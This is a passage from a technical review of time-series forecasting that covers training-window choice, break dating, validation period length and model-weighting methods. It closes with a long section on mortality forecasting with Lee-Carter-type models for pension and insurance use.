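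Djogbenou proves that, as the data grow, the chosen window does as well as the best one if the coefficients change smoothly. The evidence for shorter series comes from simulations. The table gives the typical forecast error relative to using all the data, with 100 periods and 100 series to summarize. The errors of the 100 series are unrelated to each other in every row.

| Process | Rule that ignores factor estimation | New rule | Best window, knowing the true coefficients |
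|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Break halfway through | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Smooth change | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

In simulations, the new rule comes close to the best possible choice, even for a sudden break that the theory doesn't cover. But the simulations don't test how well the rule handles a small or recent break, because the simulated break was very large and fifty periods of data followed it. The effect of the factor tripled and the constant rose from 1 to 5, with a noise standard deviation of 1.

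### Whether a break can be dated in time

All the methods that react to a break need data from after it. Casini and Perron describe the standard tests as retrospective, meaning they look for breaks in a sample that is already complete. Most of these tests also exclude dates near the ends of the sample. In Hirano and Wright's large-sample calculations, the estimated break could not fall in the last 15% of the series, which would be the last 15 values in a series of 100.

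Pesaran and Pick argue that information about a break is least reliable when it would be most useful. Shortly after a break, there are too few new values to estimate its size well. Once there are enough, a model fitted only to the new data is already accurate, so knowing the size of the break adds little.

When the mean shifts after a long stable history, discarding the old data reduces forecast error once the shift exceeds one standard error of its estimate. Being confident that the mean shifted takes stronger evidence. Searching over many dates often turns up an apparent shift of two standard errors by chance, so about three is a safer requirement. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of new values, so reaching three standard errors takes nine times as many values as reaching one. For a shift of half a noise standard deviation, discarding the old data helps after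 four new values, but the evidence is convincing only after about 36. For a shift of one standard deviation, the figures are one and nine.

The simulations fit this arithmetic. With ten values after a shift of one standard deviation, Pesaran and Pick did better by dating the break than by averaging over windows. With ten values after a shift of 0.75 standard deviations, which would need about sixteen values, averaging did better. In Hirano and Wright's late-break case, with 25 values after a shift of one standard deviation, estimating the date reduced the added error from 57 to 6.8.

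So forecasters can date large breaks in frequently observed series soon enough to act on them, as the results for the 2008 crisis also suggest. Breaks in economic series are usually smaller relative to the noise, which is consistent with Boot and Pick's finding that few are large enough to matter for forecasting. When breaks are this small, averaging over windows or combining a long window with a short one is safer, because neither method requires the forecaster to decide whether a break has occurred.

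The pension fund could not have settled the question by waiting for more data, because only nineteen yearly changes came before the apparent slowdown and their average has a standard error of 0.037. Even if the slower decline had continued forever and the fund had measured it perfectly, the slowdown of 0.06 would have been only 1.6 standard errors from zero.

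## How long the validation period should be

After choosing a training window, a forecaster must decide how many of its latest years to hold back for scoring the models. If the validation period is short, chance results in one or two years can determine the weights. A longer period leaves fewer years for fitting the models, and its oldest scores may reflect conditions that no longer hold.

In the death-rate example, the better model can lose by chance. Suppose the rate falls by 0.1 a year, with yearly noise of 0.16, and the drift model has the drift exactly right. With one validation year, the no-change model will still have the lower total squared error on one-year forecasts 38% of the time. This falls to 24% with five years, 16% with ten and 8% with twenty. But holding back twenty of the forty years leaves nineteen yearly changes for estimating the drift instead of thirty-nine. Unless the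 forecaster then refits the model to all forty years, this roughly doubles the squared error that the drift estimate adds to a ten-year forecast, from 0.066 to 0.135.

These figures assume that nothing changes. If the better model became the worse one five years before the forecast origin, half the scores in a ten-year period would favour the wrong model, and a five-year period would contain none of those scores.

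Hasson, Maddix and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Learning Ensembling Strategies with Applications to Time Series Forecasting*, prove that choosing a way of combining models by its validation score can't do much worse than the best choice available. The bound on the gap shrinks as the validation set grows. It increases only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so doubling that number raises it only slightly. But the proof assumes independent observations, and they note that the theorem doesn't apply directly to time series. Long-horizon forecasts of a single series are especially far from independent.

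### Ten-year tests in a forty-year series

The validation period should be at least as long as the horizon that matters, because otherwise it contains no forecast at that horizon to score. One-year scores are not always a substitute. Suppose a third model predicts that the death rate will drop back after a bad winter. It may forecast the next year better than either of the others, and one-year scores would then give it a large weight. But a winter ten years earlier is almost no help in predicting the rate in 2028.

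The forecast horizon doesn't affect the comparison between the drift and no-change models. With the drift fixed at −0.1, the no-change model's squared error was 0.20 lower than the drift model's on a ten-year forecast for 2008. On ten one-year forecasts over the same decade, its total squared error was 0.02 lower, a tenth as much. Both differences depend only on how far the rate fell over the whole decade, so scoring ten one-year forecasts instead of one ten-year forecast adds no evidence about which model is better.

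A validation period of $v$ years contains $v - h + 1$ forecasts at a horizon of $h$ years. If the pension fund gives up its test period and uses all the data up to 2018, it has these options:

| Validation period | Years left for the first fit | Ten-year forecasts | Ten-year forecasts that don't overlap | Independent forecasts they are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2018 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
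| 2004–2018 | 25 | 6 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1999–2018 | 20 | 11 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 1989–2018 | 10 | 21 | 3 | 2.5 |

With a test period of 2009–2018 set aside, only the forecast from 1998 remains.

The last column applies to comparing the drift and no-change models by average score, and assumes a fixed drift and independent yearly changes. Forecasts from neighbouring origins share nine of their ten yearly changes, so each new origin adds very little information. The eleven forecasts in the third row give less information than the two that don't overlap, because their average counts the changes in 2008 and 2009 ten times each and those in 1999 and 2018 only once. For estimating one model's average squared error, the eleven give slightly more, equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasts.

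In *Model averaging for Bayesian time series models*, a discussion on the Stan forum, a forecaster had almost the same problem, with thirty annual values, the first twenty for fitting and the last ten for scoring. The forecaster wanted to use pseudo-BMA+ and asked how to get a standard error, and was told that a single split doesn't provide one. Another participant suggested forecasting windows of two to four years within the last ten, with a longer training period each time. Three-year windows give eight forecast origins, though at most three of the windows don't overlap. The forecaster gets more tests this way, but they measure accuracy over three years instead of ten.

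Another way around the shortage is to learn one set of weights from all horizons together. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) tested this on weekly forecasts that many teams sent to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, each covering one to four weeks ahead. With a four-week scoring record, only one week's four-week-ahead forecasts could be scored. Separate weights for each horizon did slightly better than shared weights at one and two weeks, and slightly worse at three and four. Their disadvantage at the longer horizons shrank as the record grew.

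### Refitting after weighting

Validation scores come from models fitted without the validation years. Most forecasters then refit every model on all the data and apply the old weights to the new fits. This assumes that the same weights suit the refitted models, but the best weights can change with more training data.

Suppose the death rate's true drift is only −0.03 a year. The expected squared errors of a ten-year forecast are then:

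| Model | Training data | Expected squared error | Best weight in a combination of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | none needed | 0.346 | 0.60 before refitting, 0.42 after |
| Drift, as scored | 20 years | 0.391 | 0.40 |
| Drift, refitted | 40 years | 0.322 | 0.58 |

The drift model should lose in validation but win after refitting, because twenty more years of data make its estimate of the drift steadier, while the no-change model has nothing to estimate. Keeping the weight of 0.40 after refitting raises the combination's expected squared error by less than 2%, since the error curve is flat near its minimum. With one or two independent ten-year tests, chance will move the estimated weight much further than refitting moves the best weight.

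Validation results are reasonably safe to apply to models refitted on all the data when the validation years are a small part of the data, or when the candidates have similar numbers of parameters and gain about equally from more data. The data-generating process must also have stayed the same, because a break in the validation years can greatly change a refitted model's forecasts. A forecaster with several forecast origins can check whether the candidates gain equally from more data by seeing whether one model catches up with the others as its training window grows.

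Refitting also has to produce essentially the same model, which is not guaranteed. Bayesian software usually runs several simulation chains, and for a difficult model each chain can get stuck in a different region of the posterior. The fit to all the data may then describe a different region from the fit used to compute the weight. Weighting the individual chains can help when the chains of one fit disagree, but it doesn't solve this problem because the chains of the new fit don't correspond to those of the old one. A forecaster in this position should fix the model or its priors before weighting. Neural networks with random starting values can have a milder version of the problem, and averaging several training runs of each network reduces it.

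Forecasters may also revise their models. *Uncertainty quantification for epidemiological forecasts of COVID-19 through combinations of model predictions* (Bowman, Silk and colleagues, 2020) combines forecasts from British modelling groups in spring 2020, when the groups were still revising their models. Large jumps between a model's old and new forecasts badly hurt two combination methods that fit regressions to past forecasts. The paper suggests asking each group to rerun its latest version on past dates, without fitting it to the outcomes. This would be leave-future-out validation of the current model, whereas the existing record contains forecasts from earlier versions.

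The forecaster can also avoid the transfer by not refitting. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2026), in *From Many Models, One*, forecast US economic growth with ensembles of 1,000 small neural networks and kept their parameters fixed throughout the evaluation, so the scores apply to exactly the models in use. The pension fund could do the same by forecasting from the 2018 death rate with a drift estimated from 1979 to 2008. Error in the drift estimate would then add 0.088 to the expected squared error of a ten-year forecast, compared with 0.066 after refitting. This increase is modest for a model with one drift to estimate, but it would be larger for a mortality model with dozens of parameters, and much larger if the drift had changed since 2008.

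### Scoring records of different lengths

Few studies vary only the length of the validation period. The best evidence comes from epidemic forecasting, where weekly data from many places accumulate quickly.

Ray and colleagues compared records of 4, 8 and 12 weeks with the full history, using forecasts made up to the start of May 2021. They gave team $m$ the weight

$$w_m \propto \exp(-\theta \cdot r_m)$$

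where $r_m$ is the team's error over the record relative to that of a simple baseline, and $\theta$ is the value that would have given the best combined forecasts over the same record. If $\theta$ is zero, all teams get equal weight. The researchers saw perhaps a slight sign that 8 to 12 weeks was better than 4 weeks or the full history, but not a strong one. They chose 12 weeks and the ten best teams, and then tested that choice on new forecasts until March 2022.

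Over those ten months the learned weights beat the equal-weight median for deaths and did worse for cases. For deaths, a few teams were consistently good, and they received high weights. For cases, the best team kept changing. In July 2021 only one model predicted the rapid growth of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. A few weeks later it predicted continued growth as the wave subsided and had the worst score, just as its weight was rising. The same thing happened to another model in the Omicron wave. Ray and colleagues also computed the weights that would have been best each week in hindsight, and these were only weakly related from one week to the next. When past scores don't predict future ones, a longer or shorter record doesn't make them useful. Capping any single team's weight at about 0.2 or 0.3 improved the case forecasts considerably, though the researchers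 found this only afterwards.

Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, repeated the exercise for influenza hospital admissions, with records of two, four and six weeks and a cap of 0.3. The table gives the error of the weighted median relative to the equal-weight median, so values below 1 favour learned weights:

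| Forecast target | Season | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States total | 2022–23 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| United States total | 2023–24 | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| United States total | 2024–25 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| States and territories | 2022–23 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| States and territories | 2023–24 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| States and territories | 2024–25 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

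No validation length was best for the national total in every season. Frutos and colleagues suggest that short records suited 2024–25 because admissions had several peaks and changed quickly, but three seasons are too few to rule out chance. For the states, two weeks was best or tied for best in all three seasons, possibly because each week adds scores from about fifty places, so two weeks already provides a fair amount of data. The researchers could not carry scores over from one season to the next because the set of models changed. They still think the equal-weight median may be the safest choice for now.

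Ballarin and colleagues weighted each of their networks by the inverse of its mean squared error over the last four quarters. Across sixteen ensembles, this lowered error by between 0.1% and 4.6% compared with equal weights. AdaHedge, which gives models weights that fall exponentially with their total past loss and adjusts the rate of that fall itself, lowered it by between 19% and 42%. The difference may not come only from the longer record, because the two methods also differ in how strongly the weights depend on error. With inverse errors, a network with half the error of another gets only twice its weight, so the weighted average of a thousand networks is close to an equal average. The paper doesn't test inverse errors over the full record, or AdaHedge on four quarters. It also uses networks that never change and data that stop in 2019, both of which favour a long record.

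Forecasting software tends to use only a few validation windows. In *Measuring Time Series Forecast Stability for Demand Planning* (2025), the "best quality" setting of the open-source package AutoGluon combined twelve models with weights learned from two windows. AutoGluon's documentation page *Forecasting Time Series* gives an example of multi-layer stacking that uses five windows, with three for the first layer of combination methods and two for the next.

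Every extra window means fitting the models again. With eleven models and five windows, Bosch and colleagues needed up to 55 fits before the final ones. Extra windows also use up data. The shortest series they kept was eight horizons long, so five validation windows and a test window, each one horizon long, left only two horizons for the earliest fit. A few windows can be enough when thousands of series share one set of weights, but all the errors in a window come from the same weeks, and a strike or a heatwave can affect most of them at once. According to the documentation, a simple average often does well when there is too little validation data to tell the models apart. A single series with a ten-year horizon is one such case.

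### Fading old scores instead of cutting them off

A fixed record length gives a score full weight until the day it drops out. If an epidemic year leaves the record, the weights can jump although nothing new has happened. Exponential fading, which forecasters also use on training data, avoids this:

$$S_k = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda^{T-t} \log p_{k,t}$$

Here $p_{k,t}$ is model $k$'s predictive density for the outcome at time $t$, and $\lambda$ is a number below 1. The forecaster can put $S_k$ into the pseudo-BMA formula, or use these multipliers in stacking instead of those Yao and colleagues suggested.

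Fading also stops pseudo-BMA from eventually putting all the weight on one model. If one model leads another by 0.1 per period on average, its expected total lead with $\lambda = 0.9$ levels off at 1.0, which corresponds to a weight of 0.73 for the leading model.

Bowman and colleagues used both a cut-off and fading for forecasts up to 14 days ahead. They scored each model over the last 20 days, multiplied each day's score by 0.9 for every day of age, and gave higher weights to models with lower errors. The latest six days had 53% of the total weight in the average, and the oldest day counted 13.5% as much as the newest. If the daily scores were independent, which they were not, this average would be about as noisy as a plain average of 15 days.

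Over only a few rounds of forecasts in May 2020, the faded weights had lower errors than equal weights by about 8% for new hospital patients, 10% for occupied hospital beds and 1% for intensive care beds. In a later round that month, equal weights were slightly better for deaths. Even with such a short memory, the weights adapted slowly. One model of deaths in South East England became the best by 1 May, but the combinations didn't give it a high weight until 11 May. Equal weights also did better when a good new model joined, because the learned weights penalized it for having no record.

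Fading requires choosing a rate instead of a length, and the rate is just as hard to learn from a short series. With ten annual scores, $\lambda = 0.9$ gives an average about as noisy as one of nine equally weighted years, so it changes little. At $\lambda = 0.7$, the average is as noisy as one of about five years. To choose between these rates by validation, the fund would need a second set of outcomes, which it doesn't have. Barigou and colleagues compared validation periods of one, five and ten years on mortality data, but choosing a period this way also relies on a few noisy scores.

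For a series this short, the length of the validation period is mostly a matter of judgement. The forecaster has to decide whether the past decade resembles the next one, and whether a model that did badly in it was wrong or unlucky. The series allows only one or two independent ten-year tests, far fewer than the forty or so past forecasts that learned weights needed to match equal weights in the earlier example, so weights close to equal are the sensible default. It also helps to check how much the weights affect the forecast. Moving the drift model's weight from 0.4 to 0.6 shifts the combined forecast made in 2008 for 2018 by 0.16, about a third of the standard deviation of 0.5 that yearly noise alone produces over ten years.

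## Mortality forecasts as a test of weights and windows

The pension fund in the example has forty numbers, but national statistics give a death rate for every age in every year, usually for men and women separately. Mortality researchers can therefore test weights, validation periods and training windows on much more data, at the fund's ten-year horizon.

Insurers and pension funds need mortality forecasts because they promise payments for as long as a customer lives. A 65-year-old man can expect to live nearly twenty more years, and a ten-year forecast covers roughly the first half. *Mortality Forecasting Using Stacked Regression Ensembles* (Kessy, Sherris and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that 60 to 80 trillion dollars of pension liabilities carry the risk that people live longer than expected, and adds that mortality models have consistently underestimated longevity. Health and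 aged care planners also depend on these forecasts, because deaths are nearly always the main influence on the size of the older population (Grossman and Wilson, 2025).

### The Lee-Carter model and its relatives

Most of this research starts from a model that Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published in 1992:

$$\ln m_{x,t} = a_x + b_x k_t + \varepsilon_{x,t}$$

Here $m_{x,t}$ is the death rate at age $x$ in year $t$, and $a_x$ gives the average age pattern, in which the death rate rises steeply through later life. The index $k_t$ measures the general level of mortality in year $t$, and $b_x$ determines how strongly the death rate at age $x$ responds to changes in $k_t$. To forecast, Lee and Carter kept $a_x$ and $b_x$ fixed and extended $k_t$ as a random walk with drift, the same model as in the death-rate example.

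If the index falls by 0.8 a year, and $b_x$ is 0.025 at age 65 and 0.0125 at age 85, the death rate falls by about 2% a year at 65 and 1% at 85. After ten years the two rates are 18% and 10% lower. Old data can make this forecast less accurate by giving the wrong drift or the wrong age pattern of decline.

Barigou and colleagues (*International Journal of Forecasting*, 2023) combine Lee-Carter with four related models. Some of these models include a cohort effect $g_{t-x}$, which raises or lowers the death rate of everyone born in the same year throughout their lives.

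| Model | Log death rate at age $x$ in year $t$ | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Lee-Carter | $a_x + b_x k_t$ | Each age improves at its own speed |
| Renshaw-Haberman | $a_x + b_x k_t + g_{t-x}$ | Lee-Carter plus a cohort effect |
| Age-Period-Cohort | $a_x + k_t + g_{t-x}$ | All ages improve at the same speed, plus a cohort effect |
| Cairns-Blake-Dowd | $k_t + (x-\bar x)\,k'_t$ | A straight line in age whose height and slope change over time |
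| M6 | $k_t + (x-\bar x)\,k'_t + g_{t-x}$ | Cairns-Blake-Dowd plus a cohort effect |

These models have many more parameters than the drift model. For Dutch men aged 60 to 89 over the years 1950–2008, van Berkum and colleagues counted 117 free parameters in Lee-Carter, 166 in Age-Period-Cohort and 196 in M6. Having many parameters can also make a model hard to fit. Barigou and colleagues found that their first version of Renshaw-Haberman failed to converge on about 20 of 80 data sets, and they had to add a constraint on the cohort effects.

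### Eighty data sets from one history

Barigou and colleagues began with simulations, where they could control how the data were generated. They fitted a model to Belgian deaths at ages 50 to 90 from 1959 to 2019 and used draws from its posterior to generate 80 artificial data sets of the same size. They kept 2010–2019 as the test period. They gave the weighting methods histories that began in 1959, 1969, 1979 or 1989 and ended in 2009, or about 50, 40, 30 or 20 years of data. They estimated the stacking and pseudo-BMA weights from the last one, five or ten years of each history.

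One validation year was not enough, and the paper omits the results from that test. A single year provides 41 scores, one for each age, but they are far from independent. Five and ten validation years gave almost identical results, so the paper shows only the ten-year version, which matches the length of the test period.

In one experiment the Age-Period-Cohort model generated the data and was among the candidates. All three weighting methods rejected Lee-Carter and Cairns-Blake-Dowd, which have no cohort effect. Stacking and pseudo-BMA clearly favoured the true model, while BMA favoured M6 with 20 years of data and the true model with longer histories. As a result, stacking and pseudo-BMA, whose weights are based on validation, forecast slightly better than BMA.

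In the other experiment, each data set was the average of death counts from a Cairns-Blake-Dowd model and a Renshaw-Haberman model, so no candidate was true. BMA mostly chose M6, and occasionally Renshaw-Haberman or Age-Period-Cohort. Stacking and pseudo-BMA again put almost all their weight on Age-Period-Cohort, which had the lowest forecast error of any single model, so the combinations could not beat it. These simulations are good evidence that validation scores were more reliable than the marginal likelihood for finding the best single model, but they don't show any benefit from mixing models.

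In both experiments, forecasts were slightly worse with 50 years of history than with 40. Barigou and colleagues attribute this to Belgium's flat trend in the 1960s, which is plausible under the drift model. In the earlier example, with a yearly fall of 0.1 and yearly noise of 0.16, if ten of fifty yearly changes come from a flat decade, the estimated fall is 0.08 on average. The expected squared error of a ten-year forecast is 0.32 with the forty changes from the declining years. It rises to 0.35 with all fifty, because the bias outweighs the small gain in precision.

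The 80 data sets in each experiment provide less evidence on this point than 80 separate histories would, because they all come from models fitted to the same Belgian history and so contain the same flat decade. They also share a future, because the researchers fitted the generating models to data that include 2010–2019. Repeating the simulation averages out the random scatter in deaths, but it doesn't add a second break or a country where the 1960s looked different.

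### Weights for four countries

For the test on real data, Barigou and colleagues used men aged 50 to 90 in France, the UK, the USA and Japan, with the training, validation and test years described earlier. These are the weights they obtained for the forecasts of 2009–2018:

| Country | BMA | Pseudo-BMA | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Renshaw-Haberman 1 | Renshaw-Haberman 1 | Renshaw-Haberman 0.75, Age-Period-Cohort 0.16, Lee-Carter 0.09 |
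| UK | M6 1 | M6 1 | M6 0.70, Renshaw-Haberman 0.30 |
| USA | Renshaw-Haberman 1 | Renshaw-Haberman 0.98, Age-Period-Cohort 0.02 | Renshaw-Haberman 0.71, Age-Period-Cohort 0.29 |
| Japan | Renshaw-Haberman 1 | Age-Period-Cohort 1 | Age-Period-Cohort 0.46, Lee-Carter 0.37, Renshaw-Haberman 0.17 |

Pseudo-BMA nearly always chose a single model, as it tends to do when there are many scores. Here there were 410 (41 ages over ten years). Stacking combined two or three models in every country.

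Barigou and colleagues judged forecasts partly by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \big(F(u) - \mathbb{1}\{y \le u\}\big)^2\,du$$

$F(u)$ is the probability that the forecast gave to an outcome of $u$ or less, and the second term is 0 below the actual outcome $y$ and 1 from there on. The score is in the same units as the outcome, lower is better, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error. In the earlier example, the drift model forecast a rate of 10.0 for 2008, and the actual rate was 10.6. The CRPS is 0.37 if the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5, 0.49 if the standard deviation is 0.2, and 0.6 for a point forecast. The log score penalized the overconfident forecast far more heavily, so a forecaster who weights models by log score and then judges them by CRPS is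 using two rather different standards.

The researchers conclude that stacking and pseudo-BMA tend to beat BMA in these four countries, but the weights give little support for the claim about pseudo-BMA. In France and the UK it chose the same single model as BMA, and in the USA almost the same one, so the two methods give practically identical forecasts if the models are fitted to the same years. Their weights differed substantially only in Japan, where pseudo-BMA did worse. Its mean absolute error in deaths there, averaged over ages and years, was 759, compared with 579 for BMA and 490 for stacking.

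Japan is also the country where stacking did worse than BMA on the more detailed scores, although its overall average error was lower. BMA used only Renshaw-Haberman there, so a single model beat stacking's mixture on those scores. The mixture's overall error was lower than that of Renshaw-Haberman alone and much lower than that of Age-Period-Cohort alone, which is the clearest sign in the study that combining models can help.

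Combining the models didn't make the forecast intervals wide enough. In France, death rates at ages 65 and 75 tended to fall outside the 95% intervals of all three methods, and in the UK the same happened at 85. In the USA, none of the methods captured the death rates at 75. All five models project past trends with similar processes, so averaging them can't allow for a change in trend that none of them predicts.

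BMA was also sensitive to the length of the history. When Barigou and colleagues used 20 years instead of 30, the model it selected changed in three of the four countries. With 20 years, it selected M6 for France and the UK and Age-Period-Cohort for the USA and Japan.

### France ten years later

The researchers then moved the French validation period forward to 2009–2018 to forecast 2019–2028. Stacking now gave a weight of 0.79 to Age-Period-Cohort and 0.21 to Renshaw-Haberman, and pseudo-BMA moved all its weight from Renshaw-Haberman to Age-Period-Cohort.

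The new weights come close to showing what the earlier weights should have been. They give the best log score for 2009–2018 when applied to models fitted on 1979–2008, and the earlier weights were an attempt to predict which models would do well in those years. Stacking had given 0.16 to the model that gets 0.79 under the new weights. Barigou and colleagues reason that a model that forecast well over the last ten years has a good chance of doing well over the next ten, but for French men the best model changed from one decade to the next. This result covers only one country and one pair of decades, so it doesn't refute their argument. It is what one would expect if a ten-year validation period gives only one independent test at that horizon.

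In a related criticism, Kessy and colleagues argue that weights from a validation set can overfit and so favour models with too many parameters, which tend to forecast poorly at long horizons. They also object to using the same weights at every horizon. Their method, stacked regression, chooses separate weights for each horizon from one to fifteen years by minimizing squared error in cross-validation.

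The test of stacked regression covered 44 populations from the Human Mortality Database. Its mean squared error was 13% to 49% lower than that of the single models for men, and 19% to 90% lower for women. The 13% and 19% are presumably the margins over the strongest single models. Stacked regression also beat BMA, a simple average, and a method that screens out inferior models and weights the rest equally. These results support learned weights more broadly than results from four countries can, and the comparison with a simple average is relevant to the combination puzzle. But they cover only point forecasts, and the 44 populations amount to far fewer than 44 independent tests, because death rates in rich countries tend to move together.

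### A simulated pandemic

Barigou and colleagues also used the French data to test how a pandemic would affect the weights, by adding the artificial shock described earlier to the years 2016–2018. The BMA and pseudo-BMA weights didn't change. Stacking lowered the weight on Age-Period-Cohort from 0.79 to 0.70 and on Renshaw-Haberman from 0.21 to 0.14, and gave 0.15 to Lee-Carter.

Weights depend on the differences between models, and they moved little because the shock made every model's forecasts worse in much the same way. The shock changed deaths by the same percentage at every age, and it affected only three of the ten validation years and none of the years used to fit the models being scored. A shock that hit some ages harder than others could favour models that treat ages differently, so this test doesn't establish that weights are robust to pandemics in general. A 5% rise in deaths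 is also mild compared with the worst years of Covid-19 in many countries.

The shock had a more visible effect on uncertainty. The researchers forecast life expectancy at 50, counting years only up to age 90, and found wider intervals than those of a Lee-Carter model fitted to the undisturbed data. The shock makes the time index more volatile, and the models project that volatility forward. Some of the extra width may come from the change of method, because the researchers compared combinations of models with a single model.

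### Where to start the training window

Lee and Carter fitted their model to American death rates from 1900 to 1989, and thought the length of the history wasn't critical as long as it exceeded 20 years. Li, De Waegenaere and Melenberg (2014), in *The Choice of Sample Size for Mortality Forecasting*, show how much it can matter. They used the Lee-Carter model to forecast remaining life expectancy for people aged 65 in the USA in 2010 and in the Netherlands in 2009. Shortening the window from 40 years to 10 raised the forecast by 7.2% for American men and 6.7% for Dutch men, and by 4.7% for American women and 2.7% for Dutch women. The expected total payments of a fund that pays them a fixed yearly pension would rise by about as much, before discounting.

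They also recount a Hungarian forecast in which the choice of training window changed the direction of the predicted trend. Lee-Carter predicted rising death rates for men aged 45 to 55 when fitted to data from 1949 to 2003, but falling rates when fitted to data starting in 1989.

*Lee-Carter mortality forecasting* (Booth, Hyndman and colleagues, 2006) explains that in 2001 Lee and Miller checked the 1990–1997 forecasts, which were based on the long American history, and found them biased. The main cause was that the model's fitted rates for 1989 didn't match the actual ones, so life expectancy was already off by 0.6 years when the forecast began. The age pattern of decline had also changed, with different values of $b_x$ before and after 1950. Lee and Miller therefore started the training window in 1950 and the forecast from the latest actual rates.

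In 2002, Booth, Maindonald and Smith proposed a rule for choosing the start year from the data. For each possible start year, the forecaster fits the model twice, once with the time index free to follow the data and once with the index forced onto a straight line. The ratio of the two misfits measures how far the trend is from linear, and the forecaster picks a start year at which the ratio drops sharply compared with earlier start years. For Australia, the rule gave a start year of about 1968. Li and colleagues applied it elsewhere and found a clear date for American men, 1965, but no clear one for American women or for the Dutch. On simulated data with a steadily accelerating decline, the rule favoured the shortest window available.

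Booth and colleagues compared the three starting points on men and women in ten countries. They fitted Lee-Carter to data up to 1985 and forecast 1986–2000. The table shows the average absolute errors for the plain model, without an optional adjustment of the time index, with forecasts starting either from the model's fitted rates for 1985 or from the actual ones:

| Start of training window | Log death rates, from fitted rates | Log death rates, from actual rates | Life expectancy in years, from fitted rates | Life expectancy in years, from actual rates |
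|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 or 1921 | 0.236 | 0.177 | 1.81 | 0.83 |
| 1950 | 0.175 | 0.171 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Chosen by the rule (1962–1976) | 0.154 | 0.166 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

For log death rates, starting the forecast from the actual rates removes most of the extra error from using a long window. For life expectancy, the short window still cuts the error by about 40%, probably because errors in the drift accumulate over fifteen years. Some of the windows selected by the rule were very short, such as the one for Canadian women, which began in 1976 and held ten years of data.

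This is the best evidence in the mortality literature against long histories, since it covers ten countries and compares windows with everything else held fixed. However, every forecast covers the same fifteen years, and the researchers warn that other periods or longer horizons might give a different pattern. The differences between full methods were also smaller than they look in the table. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy for life expectancy across the five versions of Lee-Carter they tested, each with its usual window and adjustments.

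### Several breaks in one trend

A single start date can't describe a trend that changed more than once. Van Berkum and colleagues let the drift of the time index change up to five times, with at least five years between changes, and estimate the number and dates of the breaks from the data. The forecast uses only the drift since the last break but estimates the yearly noise from the whole history, so older data still affect the estimated uncertainty.

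The researchers found breaks at 1972 and 2002 in mortality among Dutch men aged 60 to 89. They connect the earlier break to smoking, which helped push Dutch mortality up before 1970 and down afterwards. When they allowed only one break, the method placed it at 1993, when nothing in particular seems to have happened. When they allowed several, the projections hardly depended on whether the data began in 1960, 1970 or 1980.

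Steadier projections are not necessarily more accurate. Van Berkum and colleagues fitted fourteen models to Dutch and Belgian data for 1950–2000 and forecast 2001–2008. Allowing for breaks improved some models' forecasts, a few of them greatly, and made others worse. One model for Dutch women forecast worse with one break and better with several. For Dutch men, the break dated to 2002 came after the training data ended, so no method could have used it. The models also ranked markedly differently in this test than they did by fit to past data, which is consistent with Barigou and colleagues' doubts about BMA.

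Evidence of a break depends partly on the model. Van Berkum and colleagues report that Coelho and Nunes tested men and women separately in 18 countries and found a break in 21 of the 36 series using the Lee-Carter model. Coelho and Nunes later found that such evidence can disappear once the model includes a cohort effect. For example, if heavy smoking was concentrated in certain generations, its effect on mortality might appear as a change in the yearly trend in a model without cohorts.

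*Optimizing the Lee-Carter Approach in the Presence of Structural Changes* (*Demography*, 2017) tests Lee-Carter's two assumptions together, a linear time index and a fixed age pattern of decline, to find the longest training window in which both hold. For most populations, the best window started between 1960 and 1990, and in most cases these windows gave more accurate forecasts than training on all the data or on everything since 1950. The windows were generally shorter for ages 0–49 than for ages 50–89, so a single start date may be wrong for some ages.

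### Weighting windows by their past forecasts

Li and colleagues avoid choosing one window. They fit the model on many window lengths, forecast a fixed number of years ahead, and raise the weight of each length according to the density it gave to what happened. If $J$ is the window length, $h$ the horizon and $y_t$ the outcome in year $t$, the update is

$$p(J \mid y_{1:t}) \;\propto\; p(y_t \mid J,\, y_{1:t-h})\; p(J \mid y_{1:t-1})$$

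This is essentially pseudo-BMA applied to windows, with leave-future-out scores at the horizon of interest. With data to 2010, twenty years of updates and a 20-year horizon, the first score is for 1991 and comes from models fitted to data up to 1971. The researchers compute separate weights for each age and sex.

They tested the method on 70 simulated years in which the speed of decline quadrupled at a known date. When the break came at year 30, earlier data received little weight at any horizon. When it came at year 60, windows of 40 to 50 years still received most of the weight. At the ten-year horizon, the last score used models fitted only to data up to year 60, so none of them included data from after the break. Any method that learns from ten-year forecasts has this delay, including one that weights models instead of windows.

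For Dutch men, with updates from 1980 to 1999, the Lee-Carter weights put almost nothing on data from before 1965, and the Cairns-Blake-Dowd weights favored windows starting between 1965 and 1970. In forecasts for 2000–2009, the weighted windows beat a single window chosen by a standard criterion of fit in most cases. The weights were more concentrated at longer horizons, where, Li and colleagues explain, it is easier to tell trend from noise. Overlap probably contributes too, since the formula treats overlapping forecasts as separate evidence.

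*Mortality Forecasting* (2019) compares dropping old data with giving them less weight. The data are for British men aged 50 to 89, with windows that start in 1950 or 1970. Two of the four models treat all years equally, and two give recent years more weight. The table shows the average percentage error of the forecast death rates:

| Model | 3 years ahead, from 1950 | 3 years ahead, from 1970 | 10 years ahead, from 1950 | 10 years ahead, from 1970 |
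|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cairns-Blake-Dowd, equal weights on years | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Cairns-Blake-Dowd, more weight on recent years | 7.1 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Polynomial surface, equal weights on years | 4.7 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 7.1 |
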